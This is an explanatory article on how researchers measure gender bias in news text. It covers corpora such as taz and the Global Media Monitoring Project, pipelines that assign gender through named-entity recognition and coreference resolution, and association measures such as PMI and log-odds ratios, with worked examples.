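# Gender bias in news text: how men and women are associated with power, career, family and home

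## What it means for a word to go with men or with women

Gender bias in news text is a difference in how often journalists write about men and women, or in the terms they use for them. Linguists, media researchers and computer scientists study it mostly by counting. They gather many articles, find the people in them, and compare the words around the men with those around the women. A common claim in this work is that news text links men with influence and decisions, and women with family and home.

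The claim that news text links men with decisions is too vague to test, because "links" could mean several things. It could mean that most of the people in stories about decisions are men, that a man in a story is more likely than a woman to have a word such as "decision" near his name, or that the men in a story make the decisions while the women are affected by them. A newspaper could do any one of these without the others, and an editor would have to correct each one differently.

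### Presence, association and portrayal

Presence is how often men and women appear in the news, regardless of what the article says about them. In WACC's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025), the latest results of a worldwide survey that samples one day's news every five years, women are 26% of the people in print and broadcast news. An analyst can measure presence by counting people or by counting mentions. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *taz2024full*, a study of the Berlin newspaper *taz*, give the example of two texts, one that mentions a single woman ten times and another that mentions ten men once each. Together, the texts include ten men and only one woman, but they mention men and women equally often.

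Gender association is the tendency of a word to occur more with one gender than with the other, after allowing for how often each gender appears. Suppose a newspaper mentions men 80 times in a week and women 20 times, and the word "decision" appears near 8 of the mentions of men and 2 of the mentions of women. The word appears near men four times as often, but only because the newspaper mentions men four times as often. It appears near 10% of the mentions of each gender, so it has no gender association in this newspaper.

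Now change one number, so that "decision" occurs near 4 of the women's mentions. The raw count still favours men, 8 to 4, yet the rate is 20% for women and 10% for men, and the word goes with women. (One extra sentence would move the women's rate by five points, which is a good reason to use thousands of articles.)

The raw count is still useful because it describes what reaches the reader. Someone who reads the newspaper in the original example sees four men mentioned near a decision for every woman, and may well form an impression from that. The rate shows whether journalists write differently about the women they do include.

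Portrayal concerns whether an article shows a person acting, deciding or being judged by others. "She announced the decision to close the plant" and "The decision to close the plant cost her her job" both put "decision" within a few words of a female pronoun, so a count of nearby words scores them alike. Only the grammar shows that the first woman speaks for the company and the second lost her job. In *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025), an analysis of the same Berlin newspaper, men appear more often as grammatical subjects and as speakers in direct quotations, while women appear more often as objects or in paraphrase.

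Kjeldsen, Schmeltz and Simonsen (2024), in *A broken mirror?*, similarly distinguish between representation in Scandinavian newspapers, meaning how many men and women appear, and presentation, meaning how the newspaper depicts them. Their checklist for presentation includes job titles, photographs and the verbs that introduce quotations. Presentation is harder to score than representation. For instance, they argue that a quotation sounds more convincing after "claims" than after "says", but many English-speaking editors would say the opposite.

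### Corpora, word embeddings and language models

A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for analysis. Urchs and colleagues' corpus holds more than 1.8 million articles that *taz* published between 1980 and 2024. They chose *taz* because no other German newspaper gave them free access to its archive, and they warn that a left-leaning Berlin daily cannot represent the German press. Findings about "the news" describe a particular corpus, often whichever one was available.

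A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Software calculates the numbers from the words that occur near it across a corpus, so words with similar uses get similar lists. Scientific American's *How Dozens of Languages Help Build Gender Stereotypes* gives the example that "dog" appears near "cat" more often than near "banana". An analyst can calculate how close any two words' lists are. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) give the standard example, in which "family" is closer to "women" than to "men".

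Much of the evidence that news associates men with power and career, and women with family and home, comes from word embeddings, and some of it concerns language in general. The cognitive scientist Molly Lewis told Scientific American that she and a colleague had examined 25 languages, and that in nearly all of them words for men were associated with career words and words for women with family words. News text fits this pattern less closely. *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) includes an embedding analysis of Google News. The most common themes associated with men there are power, violence, religion and sport, which fits the claim, but the prominent clusters associated with women often concern physical appearance, which is a different stereotype from home and family.

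A language model is a program trained to predict text, which can then write, summarise or answer questions. A corpus is evidence of what journalists wrote, and an embedding is a compressed record of it. A language model is less direct evidence of their writing, because its developers usually train it on far more than news and then adjust its behaviour. If a model writes about men at the office and women at home, newspapers may or may not be the cause.

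### Agentic and communal traits

The interest in these themes comes from psychology. Psychologists sort much of what people believe about one another into agency, which covers personal goals, status and power, and communion, which covers relationships and harmony. *Self-compassion*, a paper on self-esteem, calls these "getting ahead" and "getting along". In the traditional stereotype, men are agentic (assertive, ambitious, fit to lead) and women are communal (caring, supportive, warm). *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) divides agency into assertiveness, independence, leadership competence and instrumental competence (roughly, the ability to get things done), and communality into concern for others, sociability and emotional sensitivity.

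Stereotypes about different traits have not all changed in the same way. *Gender stereotypes have changed*, by the psychologist Alice Eagly and colleagues, combines 16 US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with about 30,000 respondents. The belief that women are the more communal sex grew stronger, the belief that men are the more agentic did not change, and the belief that the two are equally competent became more common. An analyst who puts "intelligent" and "ambitious" on one list of masculine words is therefore averaging a stereotype that has faded with one that has not. Eagly links the stereotype of men as more agentic to power, saying in Anyaso's account of the research for Northwestern University that "most leadership roles require more agency than communion".

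According to social role theory, which Eagly proposed in 1987, people saw men as breadwinners and women as homemakers, and came to think of each sex as having the character its role required. That would explain why the stereotype of women includes both "caring" and "home", and the stereotype of men both "decisive" and "office".

The best-known word lists for these traits come from a study of job advertisements, *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011). Gaucher, Friesen and Kay drew on earlier psychologists' lists of agentic, communal, masculine and feminine words to make a masculine list and a feminine list of about forty entries each. The masculine list includes "decide", "decisive", "decision\*", "lead\*", "domina\*" and "independen\*". The feminine list includes "child\*", "kinship", "support\*", "nurtur\*"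 and "understand\*". An asterisk stands for any ending, so "lead\*" covers "leader" and "leading". An advertisement's score for each list is the percentage of its words that appear on that list.

In 493 online advertisements, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% for female-dominated jobs. The share of feminine words did not differ reliably (0.57% against 0.67%), and a second sample of 3,640 postings for university students showed the same pattern. Gaucher and colleagues took this as evidence against social role theory, which predicts differences in both kinds of words. Similarly, finding more words of influence near men in news text is not evidence that words of home and family appear more often near women.

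The lists also have limits that matter more in a newspaper than in a job advertisement. They record which words fit a stereotype, so finding out whether "decision" occurs more with men in a given corpus still requires counting. They contain mostly traits and have no entry for "family", "home", "career" or "power". The open endings also match unintended words, such as "committee" for "commit\*" and "responsibility" for "respon\*", so a story about a woman who chairs a finance committee would score as feminine for reasons unrelated to warmth.

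When Urchs and colleagues applied German lists derived from Gaucher's to *taz*, they found little sign of this kind of stereotype. For 2023, their averages work out to about one masculine-coded word per hundred mentions for both men and women. Feminine-coded words appear about 2.7 times per hundred mentions of women and 2.4 times per hundred mentions of men. *taz* may avoid such stereotypes, or lists made for job advertisements may work poorly on news. The result cannot separate the two explanations.

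### What "bias" can mean

Any of these measurements may show a difference, and whether the difference counts as bias depends on what the analyst compares it with.

The simplest standard is parity, or equal shares for men and women. UN Women's *Half the world only a quarter of the news* (2025) uses it, comparing women's share of the news with their share of the world's population. Parity can be applied without further data, but by this standard an accurate report on a cabinet of twelve men and three women counts as biased.

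News coverage can also be compared with real-world figures. Defenders of the press often argue that news reflects a society in which men hold more of the powerful posts. Kjeldsen and colleagues call this the "reflecting reality" argument and answer it with Danish figures: women were 12% of the academic experts from natural science in the news, and 31% of natural scientists at Danish universities. So half of the 38-point gap from parity already existed in the universities, and the other half appeared only in the news. In *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023), women account for 24% of expert mentions, although epidemiology, biomedicine and public health have reached gender parity or better. Both comparisons depend on the benchmark. If journalists mostly call heads of department, and most of those are men, the share of women in the whole field is too high a benchmark.

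Bias can also mean treating like cases differently, such as a man and a woman in the same job. *Uncovering Gender Bias in Media Coverage of Politicians with Machine Learning* (2020) analyzed articles about Irish ministers and found that words for family relationships and roles went with the female ministers. Those references could all be true, but the male ministers had families too, which leaves open why the articles mentioned the women's more.

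The yardsticks can give different results for the same text. The invented newspaper mentions men 80 times and women 20 times, so it fails on parity. If men hold 80% of the posts it covers, it matches the facts. It also treats men and women alike in its use of "decision".

Readers' judgements also depend on the definition. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) had 354 people in the United States rate news articles for gender bias from 1 to 6, with a different definition for each group. One group looked for unequal visibility, for instance in who gives the expert quotes, another for stereotyped traits, and another for irrelevant attention to looks or family. The average rating was 2.33 for visibility and about 2.0 for each of the others.

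That is a modest shift, and raters who shared a definition hardly agreed with one another either (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The ratings from two of the language models that did the same task shifted much more, by 0.96 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.80 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A count of "biased articles" therefore means little without the definition used, especially if a model did the rating. None of the three definitions captures gender association, which is a pattern across many articles and rarely visible in one.

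### Why most studies count two genders

Nearly all of this research covers only men and women, mostly for practical reasons. Software usually infers a person's gender from pronouns, and German has no widely used non-binary pronoun. Urchs and colleagues searched their corpus for newly coined ones and found them in only five texts. Caliskan and colleagues give a similar reason for English, where methods for men and women are well tested but those for other identities are still at an early stage. WACC's survey relies on human coders and has a "gender diverse" category, but it accounts for only 0.4% of the people in news about gender-based violence, too few to compare the words around them.

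The restriction also changes what "men" and "women" mean in the results. In the *taz* study, a woman is anyone the newspaper mainly calls "she", regardless of how that person identifies. Anyone the software could not connect to a pronoun is left out of the analysis, including people whom an article names once and never mentions again.

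## Choosing the articles and finding the men and women in them

Comparing the words used around men and women requires a set of articles and a list of the people in them, with a gender for each. Women's share of the people listed can range from about 10% to nearly half, depending on the newspaper, topic, year and software.

### Choosing the corpus

Licensing often determines which articles researchers can study. Urchs and colleagues downloaded the free part of the *taz* website between August and November 2024, and *taz* let them share the articles for academic, non-commercial use. Even if they had paid another newspaper for access, legal restrictions would have stopped them from releasing the text. In *Women Are Seen More than Heard in Online Newspapers*, Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and colleagues collected 2.35 million English-language articles from more than 950 outlets between October 2014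 and April 2015, but published only a list of web addresses, so repeating the study depends on those pages still existing.

The choice of outlet can change the measured share of women by about ten points. Among the 15 most popular outlets that Jia and colleagues compared, women were 19% of the named people in Forbes and 30% in the Australian site News.com.au. The share varied more by topic. Women were 8.5% of the people in sports stories, 30.5% in entertainment and 54% in fashion, the only one of twelve topics with more women than men. An outlet that runs a lot of sport will therefore look male-dominated even if its sports reporters write the same way as those at other outlets.

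To find out how much of the difference between outlets comes from topics, Jia and colleagues calculated the share of women that each outlet's mix of topics would predict. An outlet with half its articles on sport and half on entertainment, for example, should have about 0.5 × 8.5% + 0.5 × 30.5% = 19.5% women. The share of women was about 5 points lower than predicted in Forbes and 3 to 4 points higher in News.com.au. On these figures, topics explain only two or three of the eleven points between the two outlets. The rest may reflect whom their journalists choose to write about, although the twelve topics are broad and 37% of the articles fitted none of them.

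The same check is hard to run on *taz* because the downloaded articles have no section labels. Politics, football, Berlin news and the satire page are all mixed together. If the newspaper ran less sport in one decade than in another, women's share would be higher in the decade with less sport, even if its journalists covered women the same way in both.

The choice of years brings similar problems. The *taz* corpus has four articles or fewer for each year before 1986, and Urchs and colleagues draw no conclusions from articles published before 1990. The number of articles peaks at 73,002 in 2004 and then falls, possibly because the newspaper put more articles behind a paywall from 2007. If so, the later years contain only the articles that *taz* left free to read, which may not be typical of what it printed.

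An analyst also has to decide which part of the article to read. The *taz* files store headline, teaser and main text separately, so any of them can serve as the corpus. Headlines are easy to collect, but they often give only a surname and seldom a pronoun, so software has trouble telling who is a woman. Jia and colleagues used full texts, but only of stories in each outlet's main feed, which is roughly equivalent to a front page. Women were 23% of the people named in the text and 30% of the faces in the main photographs. Politics was the only topic in which women had a larger share of the names than of the faces.

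### From names to people

An article contains names and pronouns, and software has to turn these into people. An invented story shows how Urchs and colleagues do this:

> Maria Schmidt runs the bank. Schmidt said she would close forty branches. Jonas Weber, of the union, objected.

1. **Named-entity recognition.** A program called spaCy marks the names in the text, and the pipeline keeps those that it labels as persons: "Maria Schmidt", "Schmidt" and "Jonas Weber". The pipeline also picks up general words for people, such as "mother" and "man".
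2. **Grouping.** The pipeline puts names that share a part under one actor, so "Maria Schmidt" and "Schmidt" become the same person.
3. **Coreference resolution.** A second program, coreferee, works out whom each pronoun refers to, and should attach "she" to Schmidt.
4. **Gender.** The pipeline looks at the pronouns attached to each actor. Schmidt has "she", so it counts her as a woman. Weber has no pronoun, so it leaves him out.

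The story therefore counts as having one woman and no men, with three mentions of Schmidt (her full name, her surname and the pronoun).

Each step can go wrong. If the story also quoted Schmidt's brother Peter, the grouping step might merge the two because they share a surname, and the merged actor would have both "he" and "she" as pronouns. The English-language version of the pipeline assigned a gender only if more than 70% of an actor's pronouns agreed. The German version uses the actor's main pronoun.

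Coreference resolution is probably the weakest step, especially in German. The German word "sie" means both "she" and "they", and with a capital letter it is also the polite "you". "Er" means "he", but it also stands for any masculine noun, such as a contract or a train. Urchs and colleagues warn that current tools are less accurate for German than for English, and they had no benchmark to measure the errors against. They decided against using a large language model instead, because it might add its own biases and it would be hard to check how it reached its answers.

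### Who drops out

The pronoun rule excludes many people. Across the whole corpus, 83% of articles mention specific individuals. For 2023, the averages that Urchs and colleagues report imply that the software could link a pronoun to at least one person in only about 10,300 of the 26,357 articles, or 39%. If 2023 is typical, more than half of the articles that mention individuals add nobody to the counts.

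Removing people who are never referred to with a pronoun skews the sample towards those who get more coverage, because the subject of a profile is much more likely to get a pronoun than someone mentioned in half a sentence. In the 2023 data, the women who remain average 6.1 mentions each and the men 6.6, so the rule may remove somewhat more women than men. This is a guess based on the people who remain, since nobody has counted those who were removed.

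### Counting actors and counting mentions

Urchs and colleagues count both actors and mentions. They find more men than women by either measure in every decade since the 1990s, though women gain from the 2010s onwards. In recent years the numbers of male and female actors are close, but men still get more mentions.

The figures for 2023 exist in two versions, because the same team later extended the pipeline and ran it on the corpus again.

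| *taz*, 2023 | Urchs and colleagues | *Fair Play in the Newsroom* |
|---|---|---|
| Women (actors) | 8,073 | 6,892 |
| Men (actors) | 9,088 | 9,194 |
| Women's share of actors | 47% | 43% |
| Mentions of women | 49,626 | 35,595 |
| Mentions of men | 60,008 | 56,044 |
| Women's share of mentions | 45% | 39% |

The revised software found almost the same number of men as the earlier version but over a thousand fewer women. This changed women's share by four points for actors and six for mentions, even though the newspaper and year were the same, so any trend of that size in these data could be an artefact. The long-run rise in women's share of actors in *Fair Play in the Newsroom* is larger, from 32% in 2004 (7,523 of 23,580) to 43% in 2023.

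The extended pipeline can also delete articles to make a corpus more even. Urchs and her co-authors removed about 17,800 articles, nearly all of which mentioned only men, and report that the remaining corpus is close to parity. This is surprising because the deleted articles contained about 36,000 men, and the corpus had 8,534 more men than women in 2004 alone, so the deletion could offset only four or five years like 2004. Deleting one-sided articles also removes accurate reports on events that involved only men, such as the team's example of a men's football match.

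### Other ways of assigning gender

Lists of first names can identify a speaker's gender without a pronoun. *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* looked for experts in 66,368 articles from six US outlets and checked each speaker's first name against a database of 45,376 names. The database gave no gender for 36.8% of the speakers. Journalists often write only a surname, and many Asian names can be either a first name or a surname. The researchers then took the 25 most frequent unlabelled people in each outlet and labelled by hand those they recognised. After this, 26.4% of the extracted quotations still had no gender label, and the percentages for men and women exclude them.

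The hand-labelling helps most with famous people, who here included Trump, Biden and Cuomo. Women were 24% of expert mentions but 31% of individual experts, and the researchers suggest that a few frequently mentioned men, possibly public figures such as Trump, account for the difference. Politicians count as experts because the software accepts any speaker whose sentence also names an organisation. In a check of 100 articles, only 64.7% of the extracted quotations met the researchers' own definition. Including politicians weakens the comparison with the share of women in epidemiology and public health, because a journalist who has to quote the president can't choose a woman instead.

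Reference databases work better for well-known people. Canada's Gender Gap Tracker downloads articles from seven English-language news sites every day and counts the men and women they quote, directly or indirectly. In *The Gender Gap Tracker*, Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues (2021) explain that they first tried to identify gender from pronouns but gave up because articles never use one for many of the people they mention. They now send each name to online services, some of which match first names to sex at birth, while others look up public figures by full name. They correct mistakes by hand.

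They tested the result in two ways. First, they checked the 100 men and 100 women quoted most in each of 24 months, and found that the system had the gender wrong in 0.1% of about 195,000 quotations. Typical errors involved names such as Robin and Ashley, or companies with personal names, such as the travel agency Thomas Cook. This test was easy because most people quoted that often are famous.

The harder test used 98 articles marked up by human annotators. The system found 76.5% of the men quoted in them but only 64.6% of the women. Women were 27.5% of the sources by the annotators' count and 24.8% by the system's. The tracker may therefore understate women's share by two or three points, mostly because it fails to find a larger share of the women quoted. If this error is steady over time, it would distort the measured share much more than the trend. Jia and colleagues report a similarly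 good score for gender, 97.1% correct in a sample of names, but they too kept only people who appeared in a minimum number of articles and outlets.

Human coders can use a photograph, a voice or the sense of the story to tell whether someone is a man or a woman, and can include people the journalist never names. Their work is slow and expensive, so surveys that rely on it are small or rare.

Languages with grammatical gender need a different approach. In Spanish every noun is masculine or feminine, including the words for tables and laws, so a list of male and female words is not enough. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo language model to list the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, decide whether each referred to a person, and give its grammatical gender. On 100 European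 Parliament sentences that the team had marked by hand, the model got 89.4% of the words right, though its accuracy on news could be different. Four smaller open models mostly failed to produce usable output.

Derner and colleagues then took two samples of 1,000 sentences from a collection of news that exists in both Spanish and English. In the Spanish text, masculine words for people outnumbered feminine ones by 6.0 to 1 and 5.2 to 1. In the English text, where they counted a short list of words such as "he", "woman" and "girls", the ratios were 3.1 to 1 and 3.4 to 1. Feminine words made up about 15% of those counted in Spanish and 23% in English, although the sentences report the same events.

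Much of this gap probably comes from the masculine plural. Spanish speakers traditionally use "doctores" for a group of male and female doctors, and the method counts that word as male. Derner and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that the convention makes women less visible. That is reasonable, but it means the Spanish figure reflects grammar as well as the gender of the people mentioned. Words such as "persona", which is feminine whoever it refers to, slightly reduce the gap, but they made up only 5.8% of the words for people.

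### How many women are in the news

The longest-running count is the Global Media Monitoring Project, which began in 1995 to give women's groups evidence before the UN's conference on women in Beijing. WACC's *Who Makes the News?* (2025) reports the latest survey, which covers 30,049 news items and 58,563 people in 94 countries. Volunteers coded the news of a single day, 6 May 2025.

The headline figure of 26% refers to "subjects and sources", meaning everyone the news shows, quotes or talks about. Coders give each person a function: subject in the narrow sense (someone the story is about), spokesperson, expert, eyewitness, someone describing a personal experience, or someone giving the view of an ordinary citizen. The category therefore includes both a finance minister and a shopper stopped by a reporter in the street.

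According to the Global Media Monitoring Project's *Progress on a Plateau* (2025), women's share of people in the news rose by nine points in 30 years, from 17% to 26%, but only two of those points came after 2010. Between 2015 and 2025, women's share of people giving ordinary citizens' views rose from 37% to 46%, while their share of the people whom stories are about fell from 26% to 24%. Their share rose from 20% to 23% among spokespersons and from 19% to 23% among experts. Some of the increase in women's presence therefore comes from more women giving ordinary citizens' views.

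Women were 22% of the people in stories about politics and government and 25% in stories about the economy, up from 7% and 10% in 1995. The survey used to report celebrity, arts, media and sport as one topic, in which women were 25% of the people in 2020. The 2025 survey reports sport separately, and women were 43% of the people in celebrity, arts and media stories and 15% in sport stories.

A single day is a small sample of a year's news. On 6 May 2025 the main story in many countries was the election of a new pope, in which all the candidates and voters were men. Different countries also take part in different years, so a change of one point between surveys may mean very little. The slow rise over seven surveys is much better evidence of a real change.

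| Corpus | What the analysts counted | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Global Media Monitoring Project, one day in 2025 | People in print, radio and television news | 26% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2014–15 | References to named people in online articles | 23% |
| Reuters news messages, 1996–97 | "He" and "she" pronouns | about 10% |
| *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting*, 2020 | Quotations from experts | 24% |
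| Torabi Asr and colleagues, 2018–20 | People whom Canadian news sites quote | 29% |
| *taz*, 2023 | People with a resolved pronoun | 43–47% |

Jia and colleagues' figure is close to that of the human coders, who found that women were 25% of the people on news websites in 2015. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies used almost entirely different methods.

In 400,000 English-language Reuters messages, "he" and its other forms were about nine times as frequent as "she" and its other forms. A pronoun count depends both on how many women appear and on how much journalists write about each one. Reuters also had a large business service, and in 1995 women were only 10% of the people in economic news worldwide, so one would expect a ratio of about nine to one. Raw differences are harder to interpret than ratios. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders*,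 which covers Kenya's *Daily Nation* from 1998 to 2019, finds that male words such as "he" and "man" outnumber female words by 1.84 million, but that gap depends on the size of the archive as well as on the balance within it.

Women's share of quotations in Canada's *Gender Gap Tracker* has changed slowly. It rose from 27% in October 2018 to 31% in September 2020, partly because many of the country's public health officers were women and the pandemic put them in the news. Poynter (2021) reported that the share had stayed around 30% that year, with occasional peaks of 32%. The tracker's website (Informed Perspectives) still puts the share below a third, though it now includes gender-diverse people as well as women.

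The *taz* figure is far above the rest. *taz* is a left-leaning newspaper, and in the coronavirus study the left-leaning outlets also quoted more women, with 0.39 women for every man in the New York Times against 0.26 in Breitbart. But that gap is much smaller than the one between *taz* and the others. Part of the *taz* gap may come from the software. If the coreference program sometimes reads "sie" as "she" where the journalist meant "they", the pipeline will count some men as women. Finding out how often this happens requires checking a sample of the articles by hand.

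## Comparing the words used about men and women

Once software has listed the men and women in a set of articles, the analyst has to decide which words are about each person, and then which of those words are associated with women or with men. Either decision can change the result. In the 2023 articles in *taz*, for example, the word "Leben" (life) is associated with men, with both genders equally, or slightly with women, depending on how one counts.

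### Deciding which words are about a person

Take an invented sentence:

> The angry minister blamed his cautious deputy, Anna Roth, for the long delay.

The simplest rule is a window, which takes a fixed number of words on either side of the name. A window of three words around "Anna Roth" contains "cautious" and "deputy", which describe her, and "long", which describes the delay. The same window around "minister" contains "angry", but also "cautious", which describes Roth. A wider window picks up more words about the story's topic, but also more words that describe other people.

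Another rule assigns every word in a sentence to each person mentioned in it. Roth then also gets "angry" and "delay", and she and the minister end up with the same words. Every sentence that mentions both a man and a woman therefore adds the same words to both sides of the comparison, which makes the genders look more alike.

The strictest rule uses a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. The parser should find that "cautious" modifies "deputy" and that "deputy" is another name for Roth, so the rule assigns both words to her and "angry" to the minister. But this rule yields far fewer words per person, and it can miss words that relate to someone indirectly. In "Roth announced the decision", "decision" is the object of a verb whose subject is Roth, so a program that looks only for adjectives won't connect the two.

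A parser is probably the best choice for studying traits such as "ambitious" or "caring", since journalists mostly express traits as adjectives. Words such as "office", "career" and "children" seldom modify a person, so researchers studying work and family usually have to look at whole sentences or wide windows of text and accept some errors.

For each actor, Urchs and colleagues collect every sentence that contains the person's name or a pronoun that refers to them. This probably explains why "Frau", which means both "woman" and "wife", often occurs with men in their data, and "Mann" (man or husband) with women. Because the pipeline also picks up general words for people, "Mutter" (mother) in a sentence about a woman may refer to the woman herself, her own mother or someone else's.

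### What the numbers in the *taz* lists mean

The appendix to *Fair Play in the Newsroom* summarizes the 2023 articles and lists the top ten nouns, adjectives and verbs for women and for men, with a number after each word. The heading above the nouns is "Top PMI nouns", but the line below it calls them the most frequent nouns. PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how strongly a word is associated with one gender, not how common the word is. The doctoral thesis *Detecting Gender Discrimination in Natural Language Processing* (Urchs, 2025) describes the lists as the words with the highest PMI.

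These figures cannot be PMI values. PMI is a base-2 logarithm, so the figure of 311 for "Menschen" (people) with women would mean that the word occurred with women 2³¹¹ times as often as chance predicts. The figures must be counts of some kind, although neither work explains what one count stands for. If each actor contributed separately, the figures for women and men would add up to the figure for everyone, but they add up to more. "Frau" has 234 for women and 147 for men, a total of 381, but the overall figure is 353. One likely reason is that an article with both a man and a woman in it counts once for each gender but only once overall.

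Subtraction therefore can't supply a missing figure. Subtracting the men's 147 from 353 would give 206 for women, but the list has 234. A noun missing from the women's list can still have a count of at most 100 for women, because that is the count of the tenth noun on the list. The same limit for men is 126.

The simplest score is the rate per actor, which is the word's count for one gender divided by the number of actors of that gender. The table uses the actor counts from the summary, 6,892 women and 9,194 men.

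| Noun | Count, women | Count, men | Per 100 women | Per 100 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menschen (people) | 311 | 315 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Frau (woman, wife) | 234 | 147 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Leben (life) | 140 | 182 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mutter (mother) | 128 | at most 126 | 1.9 | at most 1.4 |
| Kinder (children) | 109 | at most 126 | 1.6 | at most 1.4 |
| Tochter (daughter) | 107 | at most 126 | 1.6 | at most 1.4 |
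| Mann (man, husband) | 100 | 210 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Präsident (president) | at most 100 | 289 | at most 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Partei (party) | at most 100 | 185 | at most 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Land (country) | at most 100 | 164 | at most 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Sohn (son) | at most 100 | 135 | at most 1.5 | 1.5 |

"Leben" has a higher count for men, but its rate is the same for men and women. "Menschen" has almost equal counts for both but is associated with women. "Frau" is about twice as common for women.

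The lists partly fit the claim that news links men with power and women with family. Three of the women's ten nouns are "Mutter", "Kinder" and "Tochter", while the men's list includes "Präsident", "Partei" and "Land". But "Sohn" is on the men's list, and "Kinder" could be as little as 15% more common for women, a gap that chance could produce at these counts. Neither list has a word for home, career or decision.

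Part of the gap for "Präsident" comes from German grammar, because a woman who holds the office is a "Präsidentin". "Partei" and "Land" are better evidence because they have no separate feminine form, and their gaps are smaller. "Mittwoch" (Wednesday) is also among the men's ten nouns. Reporters use weekdays to date events and announcements, so men may appear in more of the day's news reports and fewer of the features, which would affect many other words too.

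The rate per actor also ignores how much the newspaper writes about each person. In this summary men average 6.1 mentions each and women 5.2, so each man has more surrounding text in which a word can occur. Dividing by mentions instead gives "Leben" a rate of 3.9 per thousand for women and 3.2 for men, which associates it with women. The lead that "Land" has among men shrinks to perhaps 4%, and "Sohn" may no longer be associated with men. Mentions are the better denominator if the software counts every occurrence of a word, and actors are better if it counts a word only once per person. Since it is unclear which the software does, it is safest to trust only the differences that appear in both calculations, such as "Frau" and "Mutter" for women and "Präsident" and "Partei" for men.

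### Pointwise mutual information

PMI compares how often a word occurs with women to how often it would if the word and gender were unrelated:

> PMI(word, women) = log₂ [ P(word, women) ÷ (P(word) × P(women)) ]

Here P(word, women) is the proportion of cases that have both the word and a woman, P(word) is the proportion that have the word, and P(women) is the proportion that have a woman. A PMI of 0 means no association, 1 means the word and women occur together twice as often as expected by chance, and −1 means half as often.

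For "Frau", the two counts in the *taz* lists add up to 381. Women are 42.8% of the actors, so if the word were used at the same rate per actor for women and men, about 163 of the 381 would be for women. The actual count is 234, or 1.43 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.43 gives a PMI score of 0.52. The same calculation for men gives −0.57. "Leben" scores 0.02 for women and −0.02 for men. The two scores for "Frau" differ by 1.09, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the rates per actor, 2.12. Calculated this way, PMI contains the same information as the rates.

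PMI's best-known weakness is that it can give rare words very high scores. If a noun occurs once in the whole year, in a sentence about a woman, the count expected by chance in sentences about women is 0.43. The actual count is 2.3 times that, which gives a PMI of 1.22, more than double the score for "Frau". A ranking of all nouns by PMI would therefore start with unusual words and spelling mistakes. Analysts usually deal with this by dropping words below a minimum count, but the cut-off is arbitrary and affects which words rank highest.

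The highest possible PMI score also differs between the genders. In these data, it is 1.22 for a word that occurs only with women and 0.81 for a word that occurs only with men, because men are mentioned more often and a word is therefore more likely to occur with them by chance. In a corpus where women are 10% of the people, the two maximums are 3.32 and 0.15. A list of the highest PMI scores for women will then contain much larger numbers than the list for men, even if the words on both lists are equally exclusive to one gender.

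### The log-odds ratio with a prior

The log-odds ratio compares how often a word is used about women and about men. A word's odds are the number of times it occurs divided by the total count of all other words. The analyst divides the word's odds in the text about women by its odds in the text about men, then takes the logarithm. A score of zero means the odds are equal, and a positive score means they are higher in the text about women. Swapping the genders changes only the sign.

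On its own this has the same trouble with rare words, since a word that never occurs with men gives odds of zero, and the ratio is infinite. The political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn proposed a remedy in 2008, when they were comparing the speeches of Democrats and Republicans. They add a prior, which is a set of imaginary occurrences, to both sides before calculating:

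> δ = ln [ (f + a) ÷ (F + A − f − a) ] − ln [ (m + a) ÷ (M + A − m − a) ]

The word occurs f times in the F words of text about women and m times in the M words about men. The prior adds imaginary occurrences to each side, a of this word and A of all words combined. Analysts usually set a in proportion to the word's general frequency. They then divide δ by its standard error, which is approximately √(1/(f + a) + 1/(m + a)), to get a z-score. If the analyst tests only one word, a z-score above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

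Suppose a corpus has 10,000 words about women and 10,000 about men. "Zither" occurs three times with women and never with men, and "mother" occurs 60 times with women and 30 times with men. With a prior of 1,000 imaginary words in the same proportions as the corpus, "zither" gains 0.15 occurrences on each side and "mother" gains 4.5. The scores are:

| Word | δ | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
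| zither | 3.04 | 2.64 | 1.2 |
| mother | 0.63 | 0.21 | 3.0 |

The z-score ranks "mother" first, whereas PMI would rank "zither" first. A rough z-score for *taz*, calculated without the prior and counting only whether each actor has the word, is 7.3 for "Frau" and 0.2 for "Leben".

The z-score, by contrast, is biased towards common words. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, the z-score for "mother" would be about three times as large, even though journalists treated men and women no more differently. In a corpus of a million articles, nearly every common word will have a large z-score, including words with a difference of only 2%, so it helps to publish the ratio as well. The formula also treats each use of a word as independent, but a word is often repeated within an article. One long article on a custody case might use "mother" thirty times, which the formula counts as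 thirty separate pieces of evidence.

### Why the *taz* adjectives barely differ

Before the noun and verb lists existed, Urchs and colleagues compared only adjectives. They found that the top adjectives were fairly stable over the decades and did not differ strongly between men and women. In their 2023 lists, five of the ten adjectives are the same for both: "letzten" (last), "deutschen" and "deutsche" (German), "berliner" and "russischen" (Russian). Of the remaining five, four of the women's are forms of "young" or "old", and all of the men's are forms of "political", "Ukrainian" or "Russian".

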